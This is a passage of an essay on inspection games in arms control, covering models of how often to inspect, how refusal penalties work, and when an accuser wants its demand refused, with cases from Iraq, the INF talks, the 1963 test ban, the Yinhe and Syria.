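Game theorists took up this choice in the early 1960s, when talks on a nuclear test ban had stalled because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Melvin Dresher wrote *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* for RAND, an American research institute, in 1962, and Harold Kuhn and Michael Maschler soon published their own studies. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) explains that all three worked on how best to use a quota of inspections. An inspector who uses one inspection on a suspicious tremor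 has fewer left to deter a real test.

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector checking that a party keeps a legal obligation it may want to break. After 1968, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty turned attention to accounting for nuclear material, and from 1985 missile and chemical weapons treaties raised new problems. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing, insurance and pollution. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Nuclear Safeguards Selection and Optimization* (2016) combines an inspection game with a simulation to choose safeguards for an enrichment plant.

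### How often to inspect

Suppose that cheating gains a party 2 if nobody finds out, and that inspectors who visit always find a violation. A party they catch loses the gain and suffers a penalty of 8. Complying is worth 0. If the probability of an inspection is q, cheating is worth on average

2(1 − q) − 8q = 2 − 10q

This is zero when q is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. If inspections are more likely than that, the party does better by complying.

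If the inspector were sure that nobody would cheat, it wouldn't inspect, and cheating would be worthwhile again. So when both sides choose at the same time, each acts unpredictably in equilibrium. Suppose the inspector loses 1 by inspecting and 10 by missing a violation. It is then willing to inspect sometimes, but not always, only if the party cheats 10% of the time. Raising the penalty for cheating from 8 to 18 doesn't reduce this cheating, but it lets the inspector halve its inspection rate to 10%.

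The chapter *Inspector Leadership* observes that in practice the vast majority of inspected parties comply. An inspector can get this result by announcing its plan and committing to it. A party that knows it faces an inspection rate slightly above 20% has no reason to cheat. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same effect when an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over time. Commitment doesn't change the inspector's random schedule, but it makes the party comply for as long as inspections remain.

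### The smaller penalty decides

Now suppose the party can turn the inspectors away. A violator that refuses still loses its gain, but the penalty is 3 instead of 8. A violator will therefore refuse any inspection, so cheating is worth 2(1 − q) − 3q. To deter it, inspectors have to demand access 2/(2 + 3) = 40% of the time, twice as often as before. If the refuser could keep its gain, as a state with a hidden weapons plant might, the penalty for refusal would have to be 5 to deter cheating at the same 40% rate.

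Because a violator chooses the smaller penalty, increasing the larger one achieves nothing. If the penalty for a proven violation were 80, inspectors would still have to demand access 40% of the time. If a government threatens terrible consequences for a bomb programme but answers a refusal with a critical resolution, a violator can refuse inspection and face only the resolution. In an undergraduate thesis, *Rewriting the Rules of the NPT*, Pfundstein (2006) applies similar reasoning to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider access. Declining it has few consequences for a state, so proliferators can easily do so, and a penalty for declining might help to identify them.

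The deterrent effect of a refusal penalty is also limited. If inspectors catch only 70% of violators, a violator that admits them has a 70% chance of losing 8 and a 30% chance of keeping its gain of 2, an average loss of 5. Once the penalty for refusal exceeds 5, violators will admit the inspectors instead, and raising the penalty further won't deter any more of them from cheating.

The 40% rate also holds only if a compliant party loses nothing by opening up. If opening up lowers its payoff by s, every demand makes compliance less attractive, and the required rate becomes 2/(2 + R − s), where R is the penalty for refusing. The table gives this rate for two refusal penalties, again assuming that inspectors never miss a violation.

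| Cost of opening up | Demand rate needed, refusal penalty 3 | Demand rate needed, refusal penalty 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 29% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

The 100% entries are for parties whose secrets are worth more than the penalty. They would refuse inspection whether or not they were cheating, and incur the same penalty either way, so a possible demand does not deter them from cheating unless it is certain. If refusers could keep their gains from cheating, even a certain demand would not deter them.

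Raising the penalty from 3 to 6 makes it practical to deter a party whose secrets are worth 4. But a party whose secrets are worth 7 refuses under either penalty. The higher penalty doesn't stop such a party from cheating if it is tempted to, and doubles the penalty it receives for protecting its secrets if it is compliant.

### Who is left among the refusers?

*Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) divides treaty partners into violators that no available verification would deter, compliers that would keep the treaty anyway, and "deterrables" that comply only if cheating is risky enough. An inspecting government doesn't know which type it faces. If the partner is likely enough to be deterrable, the government should set its threshold for making accusations so as to deter cheating. Otherwise it should treat the partner's conduct as fixed and base accusations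 on the probability of a violation.

Weissenberger finds that verification can be worthwhile even if deterrable partners are rare. Suppose the government has ruled out a determined violator and worries only about false accusations. If a false accusation would destroy 30% of the treaty's value, and the system would accuse a compliant partner 10% of the time, verifying is better when the chance of a deterrable partner exceeds 3%.

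In the running example, suppose 4 of the 20 violators are determined and the other 16 can be deterred. All violators refuse when inspectors demand access, and so does one compliant party in eight. If demands are too rare to deter anyone, 20 violators and 10 compliant parties would refuse, so a refuser has a 67% chance of being a violator. If demands are frequent enough to deter all 16, 4 violators and 12 compliant parties would refuse, and the chance falls to 25%. The likelihood ratio is 8 in both cases, but deterrence lowers the prior from 20% to 4%.

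This success creates a problem for a decider who punishes refusals only when guilt is more likely than not. With only 25% of refusers guilty, it would stop punishing, violators could refuse without penalty, and some of the 16 would go back to cheating. The decider would punish again only once cheating had risen enough that about half the refusers were guilty. To keep all 16 honest, it has to punish 16 refusers knowing that 12 of them are probably innocent. It can justify this if refusal is itself a breach, as it is under nuclear safeguards, but not if the penalty is meant for violators.

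Inspectors who announce their strategy have the same difficulty. Weissenberger describes the "optimal inducement strategy" that Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour set out in *Game Theory and National Security* (1988). The inspector commits to probabilities of challenging violations and accepting compliance that make it worthwhile for the other side to comply. To get these probabilities right, it sometimes ignores its detector and just announces a verdict. But once the other side is complying, the inspector would do better to accept everything, so the strategy works only if something forces the inspector to keep its commitment. O'Neill objects that in models of this kind the inspector must sometimes accuse a party it believes innocent, which a sensible government wouldn't do unless some mechanism forced it to. A treaty that makes penalties for refusal automatic might be such a mechanism, though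 governments still have to enforce it.

### Stronger evidence, weaker belief

In O'Neill's own model, the inspecting side makes no commitment. It doesn't know how much the other side wants to cheat, and its verification system gives a verdict of guilty or innocent, which may be wrong. One example compares an old verification system with a better one.

| | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
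| Violators it flags as guilty | 30% | 76% |
| Compliant parties it flags as guilty | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the other side cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of a violation after a guilty verdict | 63% | 50% |

A guilty verdict is stronger evidence of a violation under the better system, with a likelihood ratio of 7.6 compared with 1.5 under the old one. The observer should still be less sure of a violation after a guilty verdict under the better system, because the other side knows that the system has improved and is much less likely to cheat.

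The figure is 50% because, in the example, the observer loses as much by ignoring a violation as by accusing an innocent party, so when it is 50% sure of guilt it is indifferent between accusing and not accusing. If it were surer, it would accuse after every guilty verdict, and cheating would fall. If it were less sure, it would never accuse, and cheating would rise. Under the old system, the observer can remain 63% sure because accusing after every guilty verdict still isn't enough to deter the cheating.

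O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted treaties that would leave little doubt about Soviet compliance. In the example, the observer is better off with the system that leaves it in more doubt after a guilty verdict. A better system can even increase cheating a little if it mainly helps the observer make far fewer false accusations. In another example, cheating rises from 12.5% to 14.3% for this reason.

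O'Neill's inspected party can't refuse anything. *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) adds the option to refuse. A state secretly decides whether to build a bomb, and if it hasn't built one, it can prove this by opening its facilities. Its enemy sees whether it opens them, receives an intelligence report of known accuracy, and decides whether to attack. Some states would rather be attacked than open their facilities, while others lose little by opening them, and the enemy doesn't know which kind it faces.

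In the paper's numerical example, 90% of states are the kind that never opens, and the intelligence is right 80% of the time. The last column of the table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, but with intelligence that is right 90% of the time.

| | Intelligence 80% accurate | Intelligence 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| States that refuse | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that a refuser has a bomb | 82% | 11% |
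| Chance of an attack | 73% | 18% |

Better intelligence makes building a bomb riskier, so fewer states build one. It also makes innocent states more willing to refuse inspection, because they can expect the enemy's spies to clear them without the embarrassment of one. As a result, refusals become more common and less alarming. The direction of these changes is more believable than their size, which depends heavily on the model. In the model, the enemy's behaviour switches abruptly when its intelligence is about 86% accurate.

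With the less accurate intelligence, a state that has no bomb and refuses to open can still be attacked 37.5% of the time after the enemy's spies correctly report that it has none. The enemy attacks because it knows that most refusers have built a bomb and that its spies often miss one. Jelnov and colleagues think something like this happened to Iraq in 2003. They suggest that Iran accepted inspections in 2015 because continued sanctions would have been worse for it, which makes it a state with a low net cost of opening.

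### When punishment is moderate

In Helfstein's model, published in the Nonproliferation Review (2009), guilty and innocent states behave differently only when proliferation is likely and punishment is moderate. An inspection may show that a state is complying, show that it is cheating, or be inconclusive. The state loses secrets or opportunities only if the inspection is conclusive, and this loss doesn't depend on how far the state chose to cooperate.

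A rough calculation with the earlier figures shows why the size of the punishment matters. Suppose that refusing and getting caught bring the same penalty, P, that any state loses 2 in secrets by opening up, and that inspectors catch 70% of violators. A compliant state opens up if P is more than 2. A violator loses P if it refuses. If it opens up, it loses the 2 and has a 70% chance of losing P and a 30% chance of keeping its gain of 2, so its average loss is 1.4 + 0.7P. That is less than P once P exceeds about 4.7, so above that level a violator does better by opening up too.

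| Penalty, P | Compliant states | Violators |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2 to 4.7 | Open up | Refuse |
| Above 4.7 | Open up | Open up and hope to pass |

A refusal identifies a violator only in the middle row. Better inspections would extend that row to much higher penalties, up to 18 if inspectors caught 90% of violators. But the bottom row may still suit a government that wants to find violators. It loses the information in a refusal there, but its inspectors get in everywhere and catch 70% of the violators they visit.

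Proliferation probably has to be likely for an innocent state to gain much by revealing secrets to get a clear inspection result. Inspections can be inconclusive, and if observers think a state is very unlikely to be building a bomb, they will give it the benefit of the doubt after an unclear result.

Helfstein compares the model with historical cases, including Iraq, South Korea, Taiwan, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and South Africa. These cases are good evidence that states vary in how they treat inspectors, since a few innocent states that resisted are enough to refute the idea that the innocent always cooperate. They are much weaker evidence that separation needs moderate punishment and a high prior, because nobody can directly measure how much punishment a government expected or how likely others thought it was to proliferate. A historian who already knows how a state behaved may be tempted to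 choose values that fit.

Iraq in 2003 doesn't easily fit the rough calculation above. Its government had no weapons stockpiles and was threatened with invasion, which puts it in the bottom row, so it should have opened up completely. But the calculation assumes that opening up would have prevented the punishment, and Saddam Hussein had good reason to doubt that. Ukraine and Kazakhstan did cooperate, but Helfstein notes that both had fragile economies and wanted aid and better relations with the United States. They may have opened up more for those rewards than out of fear of punishment.

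## When does an accuser want its demand to be refused?

The amount of access an accuser demands affects how many compliant parties refuse. An accuser that wants the truth has reason to ask for access that a compliant party can grant. But one that has already decided on sanctions or war may find a refusal more useful than anything an inspector could report, and it can make a refusal more likely by asking for too much.

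### A model of the demand

Suppose the accuser can set the intrusiveness of its demand anywhere from 0 to 100%. In the running example of 20 violators and 80 compliant parties, violators refuse every demand, and the share of compliant parties that refuses equals the intrusiveness. Perhaps 10% of compliant parties refuse a demand to see one declared building, while all of them refuse a demand to go anywhere at any time.

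Access is worth 4 to the accuser because of what it learns. A refusal is worth up to 10 because it helps justify sanctions or force, but the accuser gets the full 10 only if its audience backs it completely. The audience is whoever the accuser needs on its side, such as allies, legislators or voters.

An inattentive audience ignores the terms of the demand and always thinks a refuser is 71% likely to be guilty, which is correct only at 10% intrusiveness. A discounting audience works out the true probability of guilt and gives support in proportion to it. An audience with a standard of proof also works out the probability, but gives full support if the probability is at least 50% and none otherwise. The last three columns of the table show the accuser's average payoff with each audience.

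| Intrusiveness | Compliant parties refusing, out of 80 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a refuser is a violator | Inattentive | Discounting | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 10 | 71% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 25% | 20 | 4 | 50% | 5.3 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 40 | 2 | 33% | 5.9 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 80 | 1 | 20% | 7.1 | 2.0 | 0 |

When the audience is inattentive, the accuser does best by demanding everything. Each extra innocent party that refuses brings it 7.1 in support, while access to that party would have been worth only 4. The 100 refusals that result carry no information, but the audience thinks most of the refusers are guilty.

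This advantage disappears if the audience discounts refusals because innocent parties also refuse. However many parties refuse, only 20 of them are violators, so extra innocent refusals reduce the justification each refusal provides without increasing the total, and the accuser loses access to the parties that refuse. Even an accuser that wants a war then does best with a mild demand.

Even an audience that notices everything can help an accuser that wants refusals. Suppose the audience supports punishment whenever a party that refuses is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The accuser then does best with a demand that makes the two equally likely. The audience supports punishing 40 parties, 20 of them innocent, even though nobody has deceived it about the odds.

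After making its demand, the accuser prefers a refusal if the support it would gain from one is worth more to it than access. With a discounting audience, this happens when a refuser looks more than 40% likely to be guilty. If access were worth 12 to the accuser instead of 4, it would always prefer access.

Refusing a sweeping demand is weaker evidence of a violation, whatever the accuser wanted, because more compliant parties would refuse it too. If a demand is so modest that only a violator would refuse it, a refusal is damning even when the accuser is acting in bad faith. The accuser's motives matter mainly when the inspected party knows them and expects to be punished whether it accepts or refuses.

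Sweeping terms alone are poor evidence of bad faith. Narrow inspections miss things, so sincere accusers often ask for a lot too. If half of all accusers want a refusal, and sweeping demands come from all of them and from 60% of the rest, a sweeping demand raises the chance of bad faith only from 50% to 63%. A specific demand is more revealing, since an accuser that names a building or a container risks public embarrassment if inspectors find nothing there, and is probably confident of its intelligence. The best evidence is how the accuser responds if the inspected party accepts. An accuser that wanted information sends in the inspectors, while one that wanted a refusal has to find fault with the acceptance or change the terms.

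### Iraq, 2002

In 2002 the British government was preparing to join an American campaign to remove Saddam Hussein, but its lawyers advised that regime change was not a lawful reason for war. A new Iraqi refusal to admit inspectors would help the case for war. In March Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser, David Manning, told him that a refusal "would be a powerful argument", according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Memos Detail Early Plans for Invading Iraq*. Four days later Meyer (2002), Britain's ambassador in Washington, reported in *The Meyer Memo* that he had told the US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, of "the need to wrongfoot Saddam on the inspectors". The minutes of a July meeting, published in PBS News Hour's *Text of Downing Street Memo* (2005), record Blair's view that a refusal would make "a big difference politically and legally".

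Officials came closest to describing the model's strategy in a Cabinet Office paper of 19 July, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the official British investigation chaired by John Chilcot. They thought it "just possible" to write an ultimatum "in terms which Saddam would reject" but which other governments would not consider unreasonable. Such an ultimatum corresponds to the demand at 25% intrusiveness in the table, the harshest that the audience's standard allows.

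The evidence about American intentions is second-hand. The Iraq Inquiry found that Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, reported in February 2002 that Washington was considering an ultimatum with the bar "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply". He sent a similar report in July. Bush later denied that he and Blair had wanted to use force, which he called the last option.

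Other evidence suggests that the British demand was partly sincere. Peter Ricketts, a senior Foreign Office official, called a UN demand for inspections a "win/win" because inspectors would hobble Iraq's weapons programmes if they could work freely, and the case for other methods would be stronger if Iraq blocked them. A colleague thought that Saddam might back down once he saw no alternative. The Cabinet Office paper predicted that he would probably admit inspectors to prevent an attack and obstruct them afterwards. The Inquiry concluded that Britain wanted to disarm Iraq, peacefully if possible, and adopted the ultimatum to reconcile this aim with the American one.

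Iraq then agreed to inspections, and the inspectors returned in November 2002. The accusers no longer needed Iraq to refuse them entry, because they could point to incomplete answers instead. After Iraq submitted its weapons declaration in December, the British government believed that Bush had decided to attack in early 2003 unless Saddam had been disarmed or had lost power. By March, the inspectors were reporting that Iraq's cooperation was imperfect but improving. Washington would not let them continue, although in the Inquiry's view diplomatic options remained.

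The political scientist William Spaniel argues that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons can't explain the war, because Washington ignored Iraq's late cooperation instead of using it to reopen negotiations. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, whose theory he was criticising, reply that the chief inspector's reports to the UN stayed ambiguous until the invasion. They add that after the September 2001 attacks, American leaders also doubted that they would detect a future weapons programme in time. If so, Washington might still have feared what Iraq would do next even if the inspectors had given the country a clean report.

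The papers show that British officials saw advantages in an Iraqi refusal and considered wording a demand to provoke one. They don't show that the Security Council's eventual demand was written for that purpose, and Iraq accepted it. The case against Washington rests on Dearlove's reports and on how little difference Iraq's acceptance made. I find it fairly persuasive, though the reply by Debs and Monteiro offers another explanation for why the acceptance made so little difference.

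### The missile talks of 1987

The Soviet Union rejected "anytime anywhere" inspections in the early 1980s. When the United States proposed them in March 1987, the Soviets surprised it by accepting, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). The next month Mikhail Gorbachev offered the US secretary of state, George Shultz, an even deeper inspection regime than Washington was prepared to accept.

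In August the United States dropped its plan to station inspectors permanently at missile plants and sharply reduced the number of surprise inspections it requested. Officials gave different reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*. The State Department said that the two sides had agreed to eliminate the missiles completely, and that a total ban was easier to check than a limit of 100 warheads each. Other officials said that the old plan would have let Moscow spy on sites unrelated to the treaty. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, voiced the same fear, and European governments that hosted the missiles had their own doubts about inspections on their territory.

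The first reason has some force, but the final treaty did put American monitors at a Soviet missile plant that still made a missile closely resembling a banned one. The fear of espionage was real. In ADST's oral history *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), Maynard Glitman, who led the American negotiators, recalled that his side would have to grant at home every right it demanded in the Soviet Union. A colleague called this the "Fruit Loops problem", because under the American proposal the Soviets could have demanded entry to a Kellogg's cereal factory.

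Some officials in Washington may have made the original demand so that Moscow would refuse it. A member of the American team wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that substantial elements of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and pushed for deliberately unrealistic inspections. He was recalling his colleagues' motives a quarter of a century later, so his account is weaker evidence than the British papers on Iraq. That motive also doesn't fit Reagan himself well. Time described the easing of the American demands as an extraordinary turnaround for Reagan, who had long insisted on strict verification, but reported that he was delighted by the prospect of a deal. Members of a government can support the same demand while some hope the other side will accept it and others hope it will refuse.

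The retreat doesn't prove bad faith either, because an accuser that is used to being refused has little reason to work out how acceptance would harm it. But the early Soviet refusals look less suspicious in hindsight, since the United States, which had no intention of hiding banned missiles, also decided that it couldn't accept its own terms.

Glitman suspected the Soviets of using the same tactic in reverse, offering more openness than they would have allowed in order to make Washington look like the party with something to hide. The National Security Archive concludes from the declassified record that the Soviet offers were genuine. Nobody fully tested them, because the Americans had stopped asking for that much access.

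### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the two sides negotiating a nuclear test ban disagreed about procedures, treaty language and whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The dispute is sometimes remembered as being only about the number of inspections. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. A visit to the site might settle the question, but it might also give the visitors a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings.

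The number of inspections needed to deter cheating depends on the number of unexplained tremors. Suppose the Soviets hide one test among 20 such tremors, and the inspectors choose at random which ones to visit. Three inspections have a 15% chance of catching the test, and seven have a 35% chance. Deterrence in the basic inspection game needed a chance above 20%, so by that standard seven inspections are enough and three are not. With only 10 tremors, three inspections are enough, and with 40, even seven are too few. A person who wanted no treaty could therefore defeat any offer by arguing for a larger number of tremors.

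Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, as Daley summarises it, says opponents of a test ban did something similar with real science. A country can muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces cheating would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions that made cheating easiest and treated any remaining chance of it as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a country caught using it.

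In this account, a refusal benefits domestic opponents whose consent the government needs. They don't have to make the demand themselves, because they can raise the standard of proof until the government has to ask for something the other side won't give. The account is evidence of how these opponents argued, but it doesn't show that the American negotiators asked for seven inspections a year in the hope of a refusal. The Soviet refusal was weak evidence of a plan to cheat, because a government that meant to comply but feared spies also had reason to accept no more than three. The test ban treaty signed later in 1963 did not cover underground tests.

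### The Yinhe, 1993

In July 1993 American intelligence concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was taking two ingredients for poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, called the evidence "solid gold" in an oral history published in van Heijst's *Spy vs. Spy* (2018). The secretary of state, Warren Christopher, said the United States had "reliable information" and was determined to inspect the ship, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*.

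China denied the charge and at first refused an inspection, saying that it had given its word and that the ship was sovereign. The Independent reported that China later offered to have the cargo checked at Dubai. China finally agreed to a joint inspection at the Saudi port of Dammam. When the American team opened the container it had come for, it found toys and ballpoint pens. The State Department admitted that none of the ship's 600 containers held the chemicals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

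Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer working at Stanford, claimed in the Stanford University News Service's *U.S. caught in its own game playing on arms control, scholar says* that Washington had wanted to disgrace China and should have raised the matter privately. He explained the mistake by saying that sources in China had told him the chemicals were on the original loading list, but Chinese customs had stopped their export. Some American officials still believed that the crew had dumped or unloaded them on the way.

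Most of the evidence suggests that Washington wanted to search the ship. Its officials first tried quietly to persuade China to turn the ship around, and China made the dispute public. American diplomats then spent days asking Gulf states to let the ship dock for an inspection, although Hua says that Washington made several countries turn it away. The accusation was specific enough for a search to disprove it publicly, which is what happened. The best evidence against this view is a remark by an unnamed official, who said after the search that he didn't care whether the chemicals had been on the ship, because the point was to show that the United States would act. He may only have been trying to save face.

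China's first refusal probably proved nothing about the cargo. Tkacik and his colleagues wondered whether China had set them up, since a country that knows its ship is clean can refuse loudly, give way, and benefit when the inspection finds nothing. They never found out, though Hua said that it was not a sting and that the Chinese had expected the American agent to correct his report. Either way, Tkacik recalled that China cited the Yinhe from then on whenever the United States claimed to have intelligence about Chinese exports.

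### Making insincere demands costly

China demanded an apology and $13 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. The United States called the episode unfortunate but refused both, according to the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US in a bad light*. A treaty could require an accuser to pay a fixed sum in damages whenever an inspection finds nothing.

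This would also deter some accusations that turn out to be right. Suppose the accuser gains 10 from exposing a violator and loses 5 from an empty search. It then expects to gain from accusing only when the chance of guilt is above one third. An accuser with 100 separate suspicions, each 30% likely to be correct, would pursue none of them, sparing about 70 innocent parties but also leaving about 30 violators uninspected. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried after the Yinhe search that the embarrassment by itself would make everyone "super-cautious". The Los Angeles Times' *An 'Oops' Episode, but a Correct Policy* (1993) argued that the failure must not end American efforts to stop such sales.

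A fine for empty searches also gives an insincere accuser another reason to hope for a refusal, because the accuser pays only if inspectors get in and find nothing. It would be better to charge for every demand, whether or not it is refused. An annual quota of inspections is a crude version of this, provided that refused demands count toward it, but an accuser with a good case may run out of inspections.

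In 1987, the United States restrained its inspection demands because it would have had to open its own sites on the same terms. Such reciprocity works only if the accuser thinks the other side might accept. While the United States could count on Moscow to refuse, it could propose inspections anywhere without expecting to host any. Reciprocity also does little between unequal parties, since Iraq was never going to inspect American bases. And it can lead a sincere accuser to accept weaker inspections than it needs in order to protect its own secrets.

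A third party could instead screen demands before they take effect, and reject those that go far beyond what the allegation requires. The Security Council did something like this in 2002, when Washington and London had to negotiate the terms with governments that didn't share their aims, and Iraq accepted the result. However, screening takes time, and the accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence. In 1993 the CIA feared that if it told China about the chemicals too early, China would get rid of them. An accuser that knows the standard can also aim for the harshest terms that will pass, as the Cabinet Office paper contemplated.

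For technical disputes like the one in 1963, Daley suggests settling some of the facts in advance. His proposal concerns a possible agreement between the United States and China to monitor the training of large AI systems. He wants experts trusted by both sides to test how much a monitoring system can detect, using assumptions about cheating agreed beforehand. They would publish the range of uncertainty even if the methods stayed secret. That would make it harder to invent a new technical objection each time a deal came close. Comparable work for the later ban on all nuclear tests took scientists two decades, and Daley concedes that an AI agreement couldn't wait that long.

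The accuser could also be required to accept any alternative that would detect the alleged violation equally well, or else lose the right to treat a refusal as evidence. This would burden justified accusations least, because a sincere accuser would give up nothing it needs, while one that wants a refusal would have to explain why it rejected a workable offer. It is hard to decide which alternatives are equally good. Checking the Yinhe at Dubai might have settled the matter sooner, or it might have given somebody a chance to move a container first. A violator can also offer one inadequate alternative after another while it clears a site, so the rule would need a short deadline and somebody other than the two parties to judge the offers.

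## What did obstructing states turn out to be hiding?

The running example assumed that violators were nine times as likely as compliant parties to refuse an inspection. Past disputes allow a rough check on that figure, because in some of them the truth came out years after the obstruction.

The rule for choosing cases must not assume that obstructing states were hiding something. A state counts as obstructing if it received a specific demand for access or information and then refused, stalled, gave a false account, or altered the site before letting anyone see it. Later proof of what it was hiding, if anything, can come from an admission, outside access, captured records, or disclosure by a new government. The accuser's own intelligence isn't enough, and neither is the obstruction, since every obstructing state would then be guilty by definition. Each dispute counts once, so a state involved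 in several can appear in the table more than once.

| Case | Demand | Obstruction | Later finding | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, 2008–24 | Visits to a bombed site and three others, with documents | Allowed one visit, then refused for years | Undeclared reactor, fuel plant and about 73 tonnes of uranium metal | New government opened the sites |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | Inspection of two suspected waste sites | Refused, and announced it would leave the NPT | Nuclear weapons, though its early plutonium output is still unclear | Its own statements and nuclear tests |
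| Iran, 2002–03 | Access and samples at a Tehran workshop | Delayed, and altered the building | Undeclared centrifuge tests | Samples, then an admission |
| Soviet Union, 1983–89 | Explanation of a radar near Krasnoyarsk | Gave a false explanation | The radar broke a treaty | Admission |
| Iraq, 1991–95 | Full account of banned weapons | Hid programmes and blocked inspectors | Secret nuclear and biological programmes | Inspections, a defector, documents and admissions |
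| Iraq, 1996–2003 | Proof of disarmament, and wider access | Restricted inspectors, then shut them out | No stockpiles, but some missiles exceeded the permitted range | Inspections, then the invasion |
| China, 1993 (the Yinhe) | Search of a cargo ship | Refused at first | No chemicals on board | Joint search |
| North Korea, 1998–99 (Kumchang-ri) | Visit to a suspected underground nuclear site | Refused until the United States agreed terms | Empty tunnels | American visit |
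| Russia, from 2022 (New START) | Inspections of its long-range nuclear forces | Stopped the inspections | Unresolved | |
| Iran, since June 2025 | Access to bombed sites and enriched uranium | Keeps inspectors out | Unresolved | |

Eight of the ten disputes have an answer. In five, the obstructing state was a violator, and in the other three it didn't have what its accuser alleged. The share of violators is therefore 63% of the eight, or between 50% and 70% of all ten, depending on the two open disputes.

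That share doesn't measure how strong the obstruction was as evidence, because most of these states already looked suspicious. Many would have turned out to be violators even if obstruction were uninformative. The individual cases give a better idea of what the obstruction added.

### Syria after the bombing

Israel destroyed the building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. By late October Syria had cleared the debris and levelled the ground. The following spring the IAEA received information that the building had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. On 2 May 2008 the agency asked to visit the site and three other places allegedly linked to it.

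Syria agreed to let inspectors visit only Dair Alzour. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, writes that Syria refused to let inspectors see the bombed site when they first asked. But the IAEA's own report describes a visit on 23 June 2008 with unrestricted access to every building, though the one inspectors most needed to see was already gone. At the three other sites, satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers shortly after the IAEA asked for access.

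Syria then put off a second visit, first until it had made "the necessary arrangements" and later until the agency had analysed its samples. The samples contained chemically processed uranium. Syria said it must have come from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. In August 2009 Syria refused access to the debris because more than a year had passed since the bombing, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA’s Syria Probe Remains Stalled*. It kept the three other sites closed, saying they were military.

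Syria might have done some of this even if it had been complying. It claimed that the building had been a missile site, and a country that Israel has just bombed has good reason to keep its missile sites secret. But the IAEA repeatedly offered to work out terms that would protect military secrets, and Syria didn't accept. Withholding the debris is even harder to explain innocently, because broken concrete from a missile building would have supported Syria's story and revealed very little.

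Syria was more forthcoming in a separate dispute. Inspectors had found unexplained uranium particles at a small research reactor, and their samples didn't support Syria's first explanation. Syria then admitted to small, unreported experiments. In April 2011 it let inspectors visit a plant at Homs and take all the samples they had planned, and the results fitted the new account. A government secretive about everything would probably have kept them out of Homs too.

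By May 2011 the agency had enough evidence from other sources to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor. Syria said pumps on the river had supplied a civilian water treatment plant, but before the bombing the pipes served the destroyed building, and Syria connected the treatment plant only afterwards.

Syria's atomic energy agency had also bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that helps concrete block radiation. The agency said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the purpose stated on the shipping papers was acid filtration, and the Syrians stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA treated Syria's refusals as one reason it had to reach a conclusion with so much information missing, and didn't list them among its evidence for a reactor.

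Bashar al-Assad let inspectors take samples in 2024, before his government fell that December. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* reports that they sampled the three related places and that the samples from one contained many particles of processed uranium. Assad's government was still a violator when it agreed to the sampling, so a party that stops refusing inspections may still be hiding something.

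Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA on 17 July 2026 about a store of nuclear material. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Israel had been watching Site 99, where Israeli officials believed Assad's government kept such material. When inspectors visited the store that August, they had to tear down walls to reach what was inside, according to Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). They confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*.

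Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The agency also listed a plant for making the reactor's fuel that Syria had never declared. The Board ended its investigation on 9 September 2026, and La Nación's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* reports that the vote was unanimous.

The original allegation concerned a reactor that had not yet received any fuel, and Syria had been hiding more than that. Some questions are still open. The British government asked for further information on where the material came from (Farrey 2026, *Syria*). Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two other places they visited in August 2026, but they were still waiting for sample results. Grossi said that the reactor would have been very efficient at producing material for bombs, but added that "intentions cannot be judged".

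### North Korea and Iran

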